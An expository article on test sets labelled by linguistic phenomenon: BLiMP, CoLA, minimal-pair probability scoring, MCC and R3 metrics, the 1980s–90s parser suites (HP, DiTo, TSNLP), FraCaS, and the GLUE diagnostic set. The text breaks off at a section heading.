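# Test sets labelled by linguistic phenomenon: how they are built and what they show about language models

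## Phenomena, labels and scores: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. To find out how much grammar a model has learned, researchers can run it on a test set, a fixed list of items with known answers, and count its correct responses. Some test sets also label each item with the regularity of grammar or meaning it tests, such as subject-verb agreement or double negation. Researchers can then count correct responses for each label and see the model's strengths and weaknesses as well as its overall score. By the late 1980s, linguists and engineers were already writing sets of this kind for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Recent sets contain tens of thousands of items, and researchers mainly use them to test neural language models.

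### Item, answer and label

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 67,000 English sentence pairs generated from templates. The paper introduces its method with the pair *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. This pair is one item, its phenomenon label is "subject-verb agreement", and the correct answer is that the first sentence is the good one.

A phenomenon here is a regularity of grammar or meaning that a group of items tests. In this example, it is the rule that an English present-tense verb takes the number of its subject. Linguists call the two sentences a minimal pair because they differ in one respect, which makes one good and the other bad. Warstadt and colleagues also use a narrower unit, the paradigm, which is a single type of minimal pair. A phenomenon usually includes several paradigms.

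The answer and the label vary independently. The pair *The cat annoys Tim* and *The cat annoy Tim* has the same label as the pair about cats, but here *annoys* is correct. Researchers don't give the label to the model or use it in marking, only to sort the results afterwards. So a mistake in a label distorts the profile but not the overall score, while a mistake in the answer key distorts both.

### Acceptable and grammatical

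*Annoys* counts as wrong in that sentence because English speakers react to it as wrong. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, follow the usual convention in linguistics that a formal grammar determines whether a sentence is grammatical, while native speakers' judgments determine whether it is acceptable. Grammaticality therefore belongs to a theory and nobody can observe it directly, as Lappin notes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), but experimenters can collect judgments of acceptability.

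A sentence can be grammatical but unacceptable, or ungrammatical but seemingly acceptable. The ordinary rules for relative clauses allow *A man that a woman that a child that a bird saw knows loves*, but almost everyone rejects it, probably because it demands too much of short-term memory. *More people have been to Berlin than I have* sounds fine until one tries to say what it means, and the grammar of comparatives does not allow it. Acceptability also depends on more than syntax. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) includes semantic and pragmatic factors, and even non-linguistic ones such as sentence length.

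Acceptability is also a matter of degree. Lappin describes experiments in which crowd workers rated sentences in several languages, some of them damaged by machine translation into another language and back. The ratings showed no clear break between good and bad sentences. Most test sets still record only a yes or no. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman defend this for their Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of 10,657 example sentences from the linguistics literature, because linguists generally construct their examples to be clearly good or clearly bad, so a yes-or-no label loses little. This defence is weaker for sentences from other sources.

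### Scoring a pair by probability

A neural language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which training on text tunes until the network predicts the next token well. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Multiplying the successive predictions gives the probability of a whole sentence. Since the product is tiny, researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

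Many experiments look at one word at a time, and for that they use surprisal, which Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, write as

S(w | C) = −log₂ p(w | C),

where w is the word and C the context before it. An improbable word has a high surprisal. Suppose that after *The cats* a model gives *annoy* a probability of 1 in 1,024 and *annoys* 1 in 16,384. The surprisals are 10 and 14 bits. If *Tim* is equally likely after either verb, the whole sentences also differ by 4 bits, which makes the good one sixteen times as probable as the bad one.

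Under the basic scoring rule, the model is right on a pair if log P(good) is greater than log P(bad), however small the gap. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Random guessing gives about 50%, so a score near 50% on a phenomenon means that the model's probabilities carry no information about it.

Much of the appeal of this rule is that it needs no extra training. Researchers have usually had to train a classifier on top of a model to test it on single sentences. Ide, Nishida and colleagues point out in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) that this makes it hard to separate what the model had already learned from what the classifier learned.

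### Why the two sentences must match

Grammar is only one influence on a sentence's probability, and often a minor one. The most obvious other influence is length. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer sentences tend to score lower whatever their grammar. Dividing the score by length corrects some of this bias, but Ide and colleagues cite evidence that part of it remains. Building pairs of equal length is safer.

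Word frequency has a similar effect. White and Arase (2026) measured it in *FreqBLiMP* by regenerating all 67 BLiMP paradigms three times, with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones at most about once in six million. In all seven base models tested (models without later training to follow instructions), log-probability per word fell steadily as the words got rarer. Average pair accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the common to the very rare vocabulary. A rare noun lowers the score of both sentences by about the same amount, so its effect cancels out when they are compared. Accuracy fell more on some phenomena.

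Even a pair that differs only in the verb form is not perfectly matched, because *annoy* and *annoys* have different frequencies. A model that always gave *annoy* the higher probability would pass the item about cats even if it had not learned agreement. It would fail the mirror item, *The cat annoys Tim*, so a carefully built set includes both.

The hardest thing to hold equal is meaning. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal account of why it matters. They treat each sentence in a corpus as the product of a message m, which the speaker means to convey, and a realisation of that message, which is either grammatical or, with some small probability ε, contains an error. If each message has one correct wording and errors are rare, then for a good sentence

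log P(good) ≈ log P(m).

The bad sentence of a true minimal pair is most likely a slip in expressing the same message, which gives

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A,

where A is a term, roughly constant from pair to pair, that depends on how many different slips are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. Subtract one line from the other and log P(m) disappears. What remains is the cost of the error, and that is the quantity the experimenter wanted.

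If the two sentences carry different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel out and can distort the comparison. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues show this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gives a higher surprisal to the correct *The moons emerge* than to the faulty *The moon emerge*, probably because people mostly write about one moon. They also imagine a test that compares *Cordelia went to the store herself* with *He went to the store herself*. A model could give the faulty sentence a higher probability because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about anyone named Cordelia, so the result would be almost no evidence of how the model handles reflexive pronouns.

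Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther have argued that a person can judge one sentence alone, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from a person. If probability reflected grammaticality, they say, grammatical sentences should score above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues looked for such a threshold by pooling the sentences of five English datasets, ignoring the pairing, and scoring them with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, using raw probability and four adjusted versions of it. The separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences never rose above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means perfect, while the same models got about 80% of minimal pairs right.

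Their theory predicts this, since a grammatical sentence with an unlikely message can easily score below an ungrammatical sentence with a likely one. The reply is convincing as a defence of the paired comparison, because the absence of a threshold between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is no evidence that a model lacks grammar. But it doesn't answer the other half of the objection, which is that people can judge a sentence on its own and a sentence's raw probability doesn't provide such a judgement.

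### Inference items and unbalanced answers

Minimal pairs suit phenomena that make a sentence good or bad, but many differences in meaning don't affect whether a sentence is good. *I have never seen a bird* and *I have seen a bird* are both good English. To test meaning, builders of test sets often use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). In an example Lappin gives from a large crowd-written corpus, the premise *A soccer game with multiple males playing* entails the hypothesis *Some men are playing a sport*.

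A suitable phenomenon label here would be "lexical entailment", because the inference depends on the meanings of single words, specifically that soccer is a sport. Swapping the sentences changes the answer to neutral, since men who are playing a sport may be playing tennis, but the phenomenon label stays the same.

Minimal pairs are balanced by construction, one good sentence to one bad. NLI items and single sentences seldom are, and that makes plain accuracy a poor score. In CoLA 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that answers "acceptable" every time is right 70.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which starts from four counts. With "acceptable" as the positive class, these are the true positives (TP, good sentences called good), false negatives (FN, good sentences called bad), true negatives (TN, bad called bad) and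 false positives (FP, bad called good). Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The score runs from −1, when every judgement is wrong, through 0, for uninformed guessing, to 1, when every judgement is right. The table gives the score for two imaginary judges of 1,000 sentences, 705 good and 295 bad, the same proportions as in CoLA.

| Judge | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | MCC |
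|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every sentence acceptable | 705 | 0 | 0 | 295 | 70.5% | 0 |
| Tells good from bad, with many mistakes | 500 | 205 | 205 | 90 | 70.5% | 0.37 |

Accuracy cannot tell the two apart. (For the judge who always says yes, the formula strictly gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show that replacing the zero counts with a vanishingly small number makes the result tend to 0.)

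Accuracy and MCC can also rank real systems differently. On CoLA's main test set, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman tried a classifier that they had trained only to tell real sentences from machine-made fakes. It reached an accuracy of 72.8% and an MCC of 0.196. A language model whose scores they turned into labels with a tuned threshold had a lower accuracy, 65.2%, but a higher MCC, 0.253. For tasks with three possible answers, such as NLI, MCC has a generalised version called R3, which is also 0 for uninformed guessing.

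### Diagnostic sets, corpora and leaderboards

The most common way to evaluate a language model is older and simpler than using labelled test sets. It is to compute the model's perplexity on ordinary text that it has not seen in training. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per word, and lower is better. Ordinary text contains constructions in the proportions people use them, so common and easy ones dominate the average. It also contains very few ungrammatical sentences. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity did not reliably score higher on 34 syntactic test suites.

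A leaderboard benchmark is instead meant to rank systems. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine language-understanding tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and matching duplicate questions, and ranks systems by their average score. Wang and colleagues say the examples mostly reflect what applications need.

A diagnostic set is a test set meant to show which types of item a system fails on. Its builder starts from a list of phenomena and writes or finds items for each, even if the phenomenon is rare in real text. GLUE includes a small diagnostic set beside its nine tasks, and Wang and colleagues say they do not expect scores on it to reflect performance in applications. Builders accept this limitation so that they know what each item tests.

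### What the builder of a set has to decide

Anyone who builds a test set labelled by linguistic phenomenon has to decide what counts as one phenomenon, how many items each one gets, and who judges whether the labels are correct.

Researchers have to decide which phenomena to test and how to group them. BLiMP puts the pair *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself* under "anaphor agreement". Hu, Gauthier and colleagues put reflexive pronouns under "licensing", along with words like *any* and *ever* that need a negative or similar context. Both choices are defensible, but a model's "agreement" score will mean something different in each set. Warstadt and colleagues say that there is "no agreed-upon set of core phenomena", and rely on what syntax textbooks discuss. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues also used a textbook to judge their coverage, and found that their suites covered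 16 of the 47 phenomena in the chapter summaries of a standard introduction.

The overall score depends on how many items the set has for each phenomenon. A model that gets 95% of agreement items and 50% of negation items right scores 90.5% on a set with 900 agreement items and 100 negation items, but 54.5% if those numbers are reversed. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman discuss balancing a set equally across phenomena, by how often each occurs in ordinary English, or by how many distinct contrasts each involves. They argue that any list of key phenomena would be controversial. They think their own corpus leans towards the number of contrasts, since linguists write papers to document new facts and avoid repeating old ones.

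An item's answer may come from the linguist who published the example, the template that generated it, or a majority of crowd workers, and these sources can easily disagree. In the soccer item, for example, if the males on the pitch are boys, it doesn't follow that some men are playing. Phenomenon labels are harder to check than answers. Any native speaker can confirm that *The cats annoys Tim* is wrong, but deciding which phenomenon an item tests takes training in linguistics, and two trained people may well label the same item differently.

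## Test suites written for parsers, 1987 to 1996

Builders of test suites for parsers faced these decisions first. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a parser usually worked from grammar rules that linguists had written by hand. It could fail to analyse a grammatical sentence, or it could analyse an ungrammatical one, an error developers call overgeneration. To catch both kinds of error, a developer needs grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, arranged so that a failure can be traced to some part of the grammar.

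### The Hewlett-Packard list

The best-known early suite, *HP - NL Test Suite* (Flickinger, Friedman and colleagues, 1987), came from Hewlett-Packard Laboratories. It groups English sentences under a long outline of headings. The outline starts with verbs that take one argument (*Abrams works*), two (*Abrams hired Browne*) and so on up to four (*Abrams bet Browne five dollars that Chiang hired Devito*). It then covers agreement, relative clauses, questions, comparatives, coordination, ellipsis, negation and tense.

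The sentences reuse a small vocabulary throughout, including the names Abrams, Browne, Chiang and Devito, verbs such as "hire", "interview" and "evaluate", and nouns such as "manager", "programmer" and "bookcase". *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing* (Balkan, Arnold and Meijer, 1993) explains that builders restrict the vocabulary so that a tester can see how a system handles a construction without being distracted by words missing from its dictionary.

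An asterisk marks each ungrammatical sentence. The first four items under subject-verb agreement are the grammatical *A manager works* and *Managers work* and the ungrammatical *A manager work* and *Managers works*. They form two minimal pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. A parser that ignores number accepts all four sentences and so gets half of them wrong.

Other parts of the list are less balanced. One heading covers islands, the parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot be moved to the front. All eight sentences under it are ungrammatical, including *Which project does Abrams manage this department and?* A parser that could not handle any complicated question would reject all eight and appear to treat islands perfectly. The list has grammatical questions under a different heading, so a tester has to use the two headings together.

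The list accepts *Me and her interviewed Abrams* and rejects *Her and I interviewed Abrams*, but it does not record whose judgements these are. The copy that circulates online also contains typing errors. *I failed to be time for an interview* has no asterisk, though the writers surely meant *It failed*, and a parser that rightly rejects the sentence as printed would lose a mark.

The suite's size is uncertain. Its numbering stops at 1,251 and includes a few headings, but later authors give about 1,500 sentences or even 3,000 items.

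Most headings are marked "core" or "periphery". Agreement is core, and inversions like *Competent, Abrams is* are periphery. Balkan (1994), in *Test Suites*, treats the marks as a rough indication of frequency and notes that frequency is likely to vary with the type of text.

The suite's main weakness was that an item's heading was also its only phenomenon label. Some passive sentences, for example, are listed under "auxiliary", so a program that collected the items under "passive" would miss them. Balkan found the same fault in most of the suites she and her colleagues reviewed, and thought it severely limited the suites' reuse.

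### From headings to a database

DiTo, a German suite that Nerbonne, Netter and colleagues presented in *A Diagnostic Tool for German Syntax* (1993), was an exception. They stored each sentence in a database with its length, the positions of its main verb and noun phrases, and a code for the type of error if it was ungrammatical. A user could search for, say, every grammatical sentence whose second clause lacks its verb.

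Nerbonne and colleagues also answered an objection to testing bad sentences, which is that people make mistakes, so a tolerant parser might be more useful than a strict one. Their example is a German request to list each secretary in the finance departments *die einen PC benutzt* ("who uses a PC"). The verb *benutzt* is singular, so the user of the PC must be the secretary. A parser that ignores agreement in order to forgive mistakes can't rule out the reading in which the departments use the PC. This is a good argument for including bad sentences in a parser's test suite, even if few are expected in real text.

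DiTo covers about 70 combinations of obligatory verb complements, in about 220 grammatical sentences and as many ungrammatical ones. The ungrammatical sentences leave out a complement, add one too many, or have one in the wrong form. For coordination, the builders systematically deleted and reordered parts of two complex sentences to produce 530 items.

In the United States, *An Evaluation Methodology for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Neal, Feit and colleagues, 1992) concentrated on how to report test results. Its tool has over 350 test items in a hierarchy of phenomena. It gives a system a score for each phenomenon and weighted averages for the larger classes, whereas other evaluations gave one or two numbers overall. Neal, Feit and colleagues tried it on three database query systems and three text processing systems. The tool helps the evaluator write test sentences suited to each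 system's subject area, so that the system doesn't have to be adapted to a new one.

### The four levels of TSNLP

TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing) started from DiTo's database and extended the approach to English, French and German. The European Commission funded the project from December 1993 to March 1996. The partners were the University of Essex, the German research centre DFKI, the Geneva institute ISSCO and the aircraft maker Aerospatiale.

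Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues (1996), in *TSNLP*, describe four levels of annotation:

- **Core data:** the sentence itself, its author and date, whether it is well formed, the category and position of each phrase, and which phrase depends on which. The builders left out full tree structures so that linguists with different theories could use the same data.
- **Phenomenon data:** the phenomenon that the item tests, its place in a classification, and the features that vary within it. One item can belong to several phenomena.
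- **Test sets:** groups that typically hold one good sentence and the bad sentences derived from it.
- **User and application data:** information for a particular use, such as how often a phenomenon occurs in a company's documents. Users fill in this level themselves.

The French sentence *L'ingénieur vient* ("The engineer is coming") shows how the phenomenon level works. At the core level, *l'ingénieur* is a singular noun phrase and the subject, and *vient* is a third-person singular verb. The phenomenon is a clause whose verb takes only a subject. Its "supertype" field contains clause complementation, the larger class it belongs to, and its "presupposition" field lists agreement in clauses and in noun phrases. Its "interaction" field contains "none" because no other phenomenon is involved.

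The presupposition field is probably the cleverest part of the design. A parser that cannot match a singular subject with a singular verb will fail on *L'ingénieur vient* even if its rules for intransitive verbs are correct. A tester who runs the agreement items first can therefore tell an agreement failure from a complementation failure. The headings in the Hewlett-Packard list don't give this information.

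### One feature at a time

An item must not fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon it tests. Lehmann and colleagues therefore require each item to focus on a single phenomenon, or even a single feature, that distinguishes it from all other items. They also tell writers to use short declarative sentences, avoid modifiers, and avoid ambiguous words unless the item tests ambiguity. Items then become more complex step by step.

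Bad sentences come from good ones by one or more of four operations.

| Operation | Good sentence | Bad sentence | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | *L'ingénieur vient* | *L'ingénieur viens* | The verb takes the wrong person |
| Addition | *Der Manager arbeitet* ("The manager works") | *Der Manager arbeitet den Vortrag* | An intransitive verb gets an object, "the lecture" |
| Deletion | *Der Manager hält den Vortrag* ("The manager gives the lecture") | *Der Manager hält* | The verb loses its obligatory object |
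| Permutation | *He saw the boy* | *He the boy saw* | Verb and object swap places |

A bad sentence made like this has a known cause. If a parser accepts *L'ingénieur viens*, the developer knows to look at person agreement.

The recipe doesn't guarantee an unacceptable sentence, though. Nerbonne and colleagues had already warned that it seems impossible to write large numbers of sentences without some unintended readings, and that an asterisk means only that a string is unacceptable without special context. Users of the Hewlett-Packard suite had complained that it had too many asterisks. German *halten* can also mean "to stop", so the deletion example in the table, *Der Manager hält*, is an acceptable way to say that the manager is pulling over. A parser that accepts it may be right, and the only way to tell is to look at the parser's analysis. Nerbonne and colleagues therefore advise against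 using any suite without analysing the errors.

### Uneven coverage

Balkan and colleagues planned several hundred items per language. By December 1995 the project had roughly 5,000 for each, partly because a program had generated some of them. Lehmann and colleagues give the counts by phenomenon, shown here with good items before the slash and bad items after it.

| Phenomenon | English | German | French |
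|---|---|---|---|
| Complementation in clauses | 148 / 863 | 218 / 246 | 188 / 567 |
| Agreement in clauses | 68 / 55 | 224 / 175 | 104 / 183 |
| Modification in clauses | – | – | 329 / 63 |
| Complementation in noun phrases | 10 / 27 | – | 12 / 28 |
| Agreement in noun phrases | 201 / 995 | 299 / 1,732 | 272 / 1,082 |
| Modification in noun phrases | 301 / 484 | 53 / 60 | – |
| Diathesis (active, passive and so on) | 157 / 124 | 147 / 148 | 176 / 119 |
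| Tense, aspect and modality | 157 / 39 | 186 / 134 | 77 / 275 |
| Sentence types | 80 / 100 | 105 / 14 | 389 / 387 |
| Coordination | 147 / 186 | 105 / 429 | 379 / 319 |
| Negation | 289 / 129 | 82 / 210 | 68 / 100 |
| Word order | – | 60 / 160 | 7 / 7 |
| Extragrammatical (parentheticals and the like) | 24 / 34 | 253 / 0 | – |
| Total | 1,582 / 3,036 | 1,732 / 3,308 | 2,001 / 3,130 |

Of the 3,036 bad English items, 995 test agreement inside noun phrases, as in *those heavy book*. More than half of the bad German items test the same phenomenon. These items are probably so common because agreement errors are easy to make in bulk. A writer or a program can replace each form of a determiner, adjective or noun with every wrong form. English has no items for word order, even though the project's example of permutation, *He the boy saw*, is an English word-order error.

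Plain accuracy over the whole set would be as misleading here as in CoLA, since a parser that rejected every English item would be right 66% of the time. Lehmann and colleagues call the database a "virtual" test suite, from which each user extracts the part they need. Their sample query retrieves all grammatical sentences that test subject-verb agreement and have a pronoun as subject.

### Trials on three systems

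Aerospatiale tested a commercial grammar checker on the French items, without access to its internal rules. The checker often failed to detect bad items. It did well on agreement in clauses and noun phrases, for both good and bad items, but badly on complementation, especially in adjective phrases. It handled full sentences better than fragments, and it could not fully analyse 19% of the items.

A list like this is useful to a buyer because it shows which mistakes a human proofreader would still have to catch. An average would have hidden them, because about 40% of the bad French items in the December 1995 table are agreement errors, the type the checker handled best.

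At Essex, researchers tested a checker for controlled English, a restricted form of the language for technical writing. They had to write many new items because a large share of the checker's rules concerned particular words, while the suite concentrated on syntax. The DFKI team connected the German items directly to its own parser and ran them overnight after each change to the grammar to see what had improved or broken. Oepen and Flickinger (1998), in *Towards Systematic Grammar Profiling*, later assessed TSNLP for the same purpose in a large grammar project spread over several sites.

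Norbert Broeker measured how much of a large German grammar test suites cover by recording which rules were used to process the test sentences. Two large suites exercised less than half of the grammar, and 10 to 30% of the testing time was redundant. Counting rules is a more objective measure of coverage than a textbook's list of topics, but it works only for systems with explicit rules, which neural networks don't have.

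### Suites and corpora

The alternative to a suite was a test corpus, a collection of naturally occurring text. Balkan and colleagues considered the two complementary. A suite may test phenomena that never occur in real text, which a corpus avoids. But real sentences mix many phenomena, most corpora then had no annotation, and the errors in them were not labelled. A developer looking for the cause of a failure would therefore prefer a suite, and a customer checking how a system will cope with the company's documents would prefer a corpus.

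A suite alone also can't show which of two systems is better. Nerbonne and colleagues imagine one system that is better at dependencies across several clauses and another that is better at simple clauses. Most people would prefer the second, but real comparisons are seldom so easy, and experts disagree on how much each area of grammar matters. Corpus frequencies could serve as weights, but Nerbonne and colleagues lacked this data and doubted that frequency was enough, since a construction's importance also depends on the application.

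They annotated only properties on which linguists broadly agree, so that the suite would be useful to people with different theories. They left out, for instance, whether an adverb attaches to the verb phrase or to the whole sentence. They also acknowledged that this left them unable to test some important areas.

Most builders also thought that test suites worked better for syntax than for meaning. Balkan gives two reasons. Linguists understood and had documented syntax better than semantics and pragmatics, and meaning often depends on context, so testing it can require a sequence of sentences. The Hewlett-Packard list shows the difficulty. It has a few items about meaning, such as *He was working*, with the comment that it entails *He worked*, but the suite has no procedure for checking whether a system draws that inference.

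### FraCaS: testing meaning by inference

FraCaS (A Framework for Computational Semantics), another European project, supplied such a procedure. It ran from January 1994 to March 1996 with partners in Amsterdam, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Saarbrücken and Stuttgart. Its members held competing theories of meaning and needed a test that did not favour any one theory. In *Using the Framework* (1996), Cooper, Crouch and colleagues argue that the ability to draw inferences is central to understanding meaning. A system should therefore read some sentences and a question, all in ordinary English, and decide whether the answer follows from the sentences.

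The suite contains 346 problems. In one, the premise is that an Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature, and the question is whether any Irishman has won a Nobel prize. The answer is yes. When the premise and question are swapped, the answer is "don't know". With *no*, the general statement implies the specific one instead. If no delegate finished the report, then none finished it on time, but if none finished it on time, some may have finished it late.

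The section on quantifiers tests 16 of them, from *every* and *most* to *at most ten*, in five inference patterns each, which makes 80 problems. It varies the inference in the same controlled way that TSNLP varied syntax.

Cooper and colleagues included invalid inferences because a suite with only valid ones would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating". A system could pass such a suite by saying yes every time. They knew this made the task harder in principle, because a program that has found no proof may not have searched long enough, and no general method can settle every case in a logic as expressive as ordinary language. They considered using only questions whose answer is a definite yes or no, but thought people's ability to see that something does not follow was just as important.

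MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, later put the problems into a machine-readable format and counted them by topic:

| Topic | Problems |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 80 |
| Temporal reference | 75 |
| Ellipsis | 55 |
| Plurals | 33 |
| Comparatives | 31 |
| Anaphora | 28 |
| Adjectives | 23 |
| Attitudes (*know*, *see* and similar verbs) | 13 |
| Verbs | 8 |

FraCaS has only eight problems on verbs, so one mistake changes the score for that topic by 12.5 percentage points. The answers are also unbalanced, with 180 yes, 94 "don't know" and 31 no. The remaining 41 are more complicated, and four problems have no question. MacCartney also turned the questions into statements, which gave the set the premise-and-hypothesis form of natural language inference, and the diagnostic set in GLUE later borrowed from it. One 2025 survey credits FraCaS to Stanford University, probably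 because Stanford hosts MacCartney's version, but his *Downloads* page correctly lists the FraCaS Consortium as the creator.

The 41 complicated answers show how hard it is to write a simple answer key for questions about meaning. In one problem, the premise is that Smith wrote to a representative every week, and the question is whether there is a representative to whom Smith wrote every week. The answer is yes if the premise means that it was always the same person, and unknown otherwise. In another, the premises are that all mice are small animals and that Mickey is a large mouse, and the question is whether Mickey is small. The printed answer, given with question marks, is "Yes for a mouse" and "No for an animal". These look reversed, since a large mouse is small for an animal.

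Two decades later, Cooper, Chatzikyriakidis and Dobnik (*Testing the FraCaS test suite*) gave 15 of the FraCaS problems to students, university staff and friends. They recommend that, for an ambiguous premise, a system should find at least one reading on which the inference holds. This rule is sensible for theorem provers but cannot be applied to a model that returns only a label, because nobody can see which reading the model used.

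In the original report, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues wrote that solving the more elementary problems in this form "should perhaps not be counted for very much". More than half of the problems have a single premise, and the rest rarely have more than three. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be much harder to draw the same inferences from a long text, because a system would first have to find the relevant premises and discard everything else.

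## Sentences labelled by experts: the GLUE diagnostic set and annotated CoLA

The builders of the 1990s suites wrote each sentence to test a chosen phenomenon. A builder can also take sentences from existing texts, such as news reports or linguistics articles, and ask an expert to label the phenomena in them. These sentences have a richer vocabulary and more natural wording, but they often combine several phenomena and so need several labels.

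In a 2010 trial, Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues analysed 90 inference pairs from an existing test set. They found 205 instances of linguistic phenomena in five broad classes, an average of more than two per pair, according to a survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025).

Two later sets are larger and better known. Experts made the GLUE diagnostic set by editing sentences to form pairs and labelling the pairs. An expert labelled the sentences in annotated CoLA without changing them.

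### How the GLUE items were made

Wang and colleagues began with a list of phenomena based roughly on FraCaS. For each phenomenon, they looked for a suitable sentence in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers. They made two minimally edited versions of it to form a pair, then decided whether each sentence follows from the other. Each pair gives two items, and the set has 1,100 in all.

One pair consists of *I have never seen a hummingbird not flying* and *I have never seen a hummingbird*. If the first sentence is the premise, the answer is "neutral", because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight or may never have seen one at all. If the second is the premise, the answer is "entailment", because a person who has never seen any hummingbird has never seen one at rest. Both items have the phenomenon labels "quantifiers" and "double negation".

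Where they could, Wang and colleagues made several pairs from one source sentence. *Everyone has a set of principles to live by* appears in pairs with *someone* and with *no one* in place of *everyone*. As a hypothesis, the *everyone* sentence is neutral after the *someone* sentence and a contradiction after the *no one* sentence. A model that ignored the premise would have to give the same answer both times, so it would get at least one of them wrong. (The published file gives the source of these sentences as "Artificial", so not all of the material comes from real text.)

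This precaution matters because crowd-written NLI data often contains shortcuts. If workers tend to use words like *nobody* when they write contradictions, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees *nobody* in the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by training two simple classifiers on hypotheses alone, one from SNLI and one from MNLI, two large crowd-written corpora. On the diagnostic set, the classifiers were right 32.7% and 36.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among three answers. The check rules out shortcuts that a classifier can learn from the hypotheses in those two corpora, but not shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as counting the words they share.

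### Thirty-three tags in four groups

The labels have two levels. There are 33 fine categories, which Wang and colleagues group into four broad ones:

| Broad category | Fine categories | Items | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (word meaning) | 7 | 368 | 41.8% | 31.0% | 27.2% |
| Predicate-argument structure (how the parts of a sentence combine) | 12 | 424 | 49.3% | 37.0% | 13.7% |
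| Logic | 12 | 364 | 35.4% | 37.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledge | 2 | 284 | 41.9% | 26.4% | 31.7% |

The item counts add up to 1,440, so an item belongs to 1.3 broad categories on average.

Some fine-grained categories have precise definitions. "Restrictivity", for example, concerns whether a modifier narrows what a noun refers to. *I finished all of my homework due today* does not entail that no homework is left, because "due today" picks out part of the homework. In *those pesky bedbugs*, however, "pesky" only adds a comment, so a sentence about getting rid of them all entails the same sentence without that word. "Factivity" covers words that determine whether an embedded statement is true. *I recognize that X* and *I did not recognize that X* both entail X, while *I believe that X* does not.

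Other boundaries are a matter of choice. The inference from *most* to *many* counts as word meaning, under "quantifiers", while the inference from *all parakeets* to *my parakeet* counts as logic, under "universal". Ellipsis has its own category, although many linguists treat it as a kind of anaphora. "World knowledge" covers what a person could easily state as a fact, such as that Mount Fuji is in Japan, and "common sense" covers less easily stated knowledge, such as that shock waves across the globe mean people were unprepared. Wang and colleagues admit that the categories and the placement of items in them are debatable, and say that they follow no particular linguistic theory.

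The experts also had to decide when two sentences are about the same thing. *The dog is brown* contradicts *The animal is white* only if the dog is the animal. Under the GLUE rule, which AL Jallad and colleagues reprint, two sentences are about the same thing if they describe a noun in the same way. Two verbs describe the same event only if their main participants match, unless some other detail identifies the event. *John gave Gary a dollar* and *Gary gave John a dollar* would therefore be neutral, since both could have happened. Wang and colleagues advise anyone who dislikes such rulings to merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single answer, "not entailment", which removes most of the disputes.

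### R3 and the human baseline

Because the three answers are not equally common, Wang and colleagues score the set with R3, the three-answer version of MCC, which Jan Gorodkin published in 2004. Let s be the number of items, c the number that the model gets right, tₖ the number of items whose correct answer is k, and pₖ the number of times the model answers k. Then

R3 = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²)],

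where each sum runs over the three answers. Σ pₖtₖ, divided by s, is the number of correct answers one would expect if the model kept its mix of answers but gave them out at random. A model that always says "entailment" gets exactly that number right, so the top line is zero.

The best of the original baseline models got an R3 of 0.28 on this set, and six researchers in natural language processing averaged 0.80 on a random sample of 50 pairs (100 items). If a model gives the three answers in the right proportions on this set, an R3 of 0.28 means that it is right about 53% of the time, and 0.80 means about 87%.

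Agreement among the six researchers was good, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73. This measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. However, their average score of 0.80 means that they disagreed with the answer key on roughly one item in eight. Some of these disagreements will be mistakes by the experts, and others probably involve items where the key is open to dispute.

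Wang and colleagues report agreement on the answers but not on the phenomenon labels, so we don't know whether six researchers would also have agreed that the hummingbird pair belongs under "quantifiers".

### What the fine categories showed in 2018

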